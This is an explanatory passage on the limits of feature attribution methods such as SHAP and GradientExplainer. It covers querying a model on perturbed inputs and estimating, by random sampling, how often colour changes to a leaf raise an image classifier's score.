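*Addressing biases and limitations in feature attribution for circRNA modification profiling*, a paper on chemical changes to circular RNA molecules, cites impossibility results as a reason to validate biological claims with more than SHAP scores.

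### Querying the model near the input

For questions about local behaviour, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on altered inputs. For sin(2πx) at x = 1, outputs of −0.31 at 0.95 and 0.31 at 1.05 show that the output rises between those points. By their analysis, this approach takes about 20,000 evaluations for a model with ten features. That is practical for a small model, but it suggests that a full answer for every pixel of a photograph would take a lot of computation.

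A narrower question can take far fewer model evaluations. Suppose a user wants to know how often changing the colour of a leaf raises a network's "butterfly" score. If the user tries 100 random colour changes, the estimated share that raise the score has a standard error of at most 5 percentage points, however many pixels the leaf covers. This takes 100 forward passes and no gradients, while a default GradientExplainer map of one class takes 200 gradients.

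The result applies only to the kinds of change the user sampled. A random sample of 100 can miss rare colour changes that would make the score drop sharply, just as a small reference set can miss rare images. The user also has to decide which colours are realistic for a leaf, which is much like choosing a reference or the replacement pixels in a deletion test.
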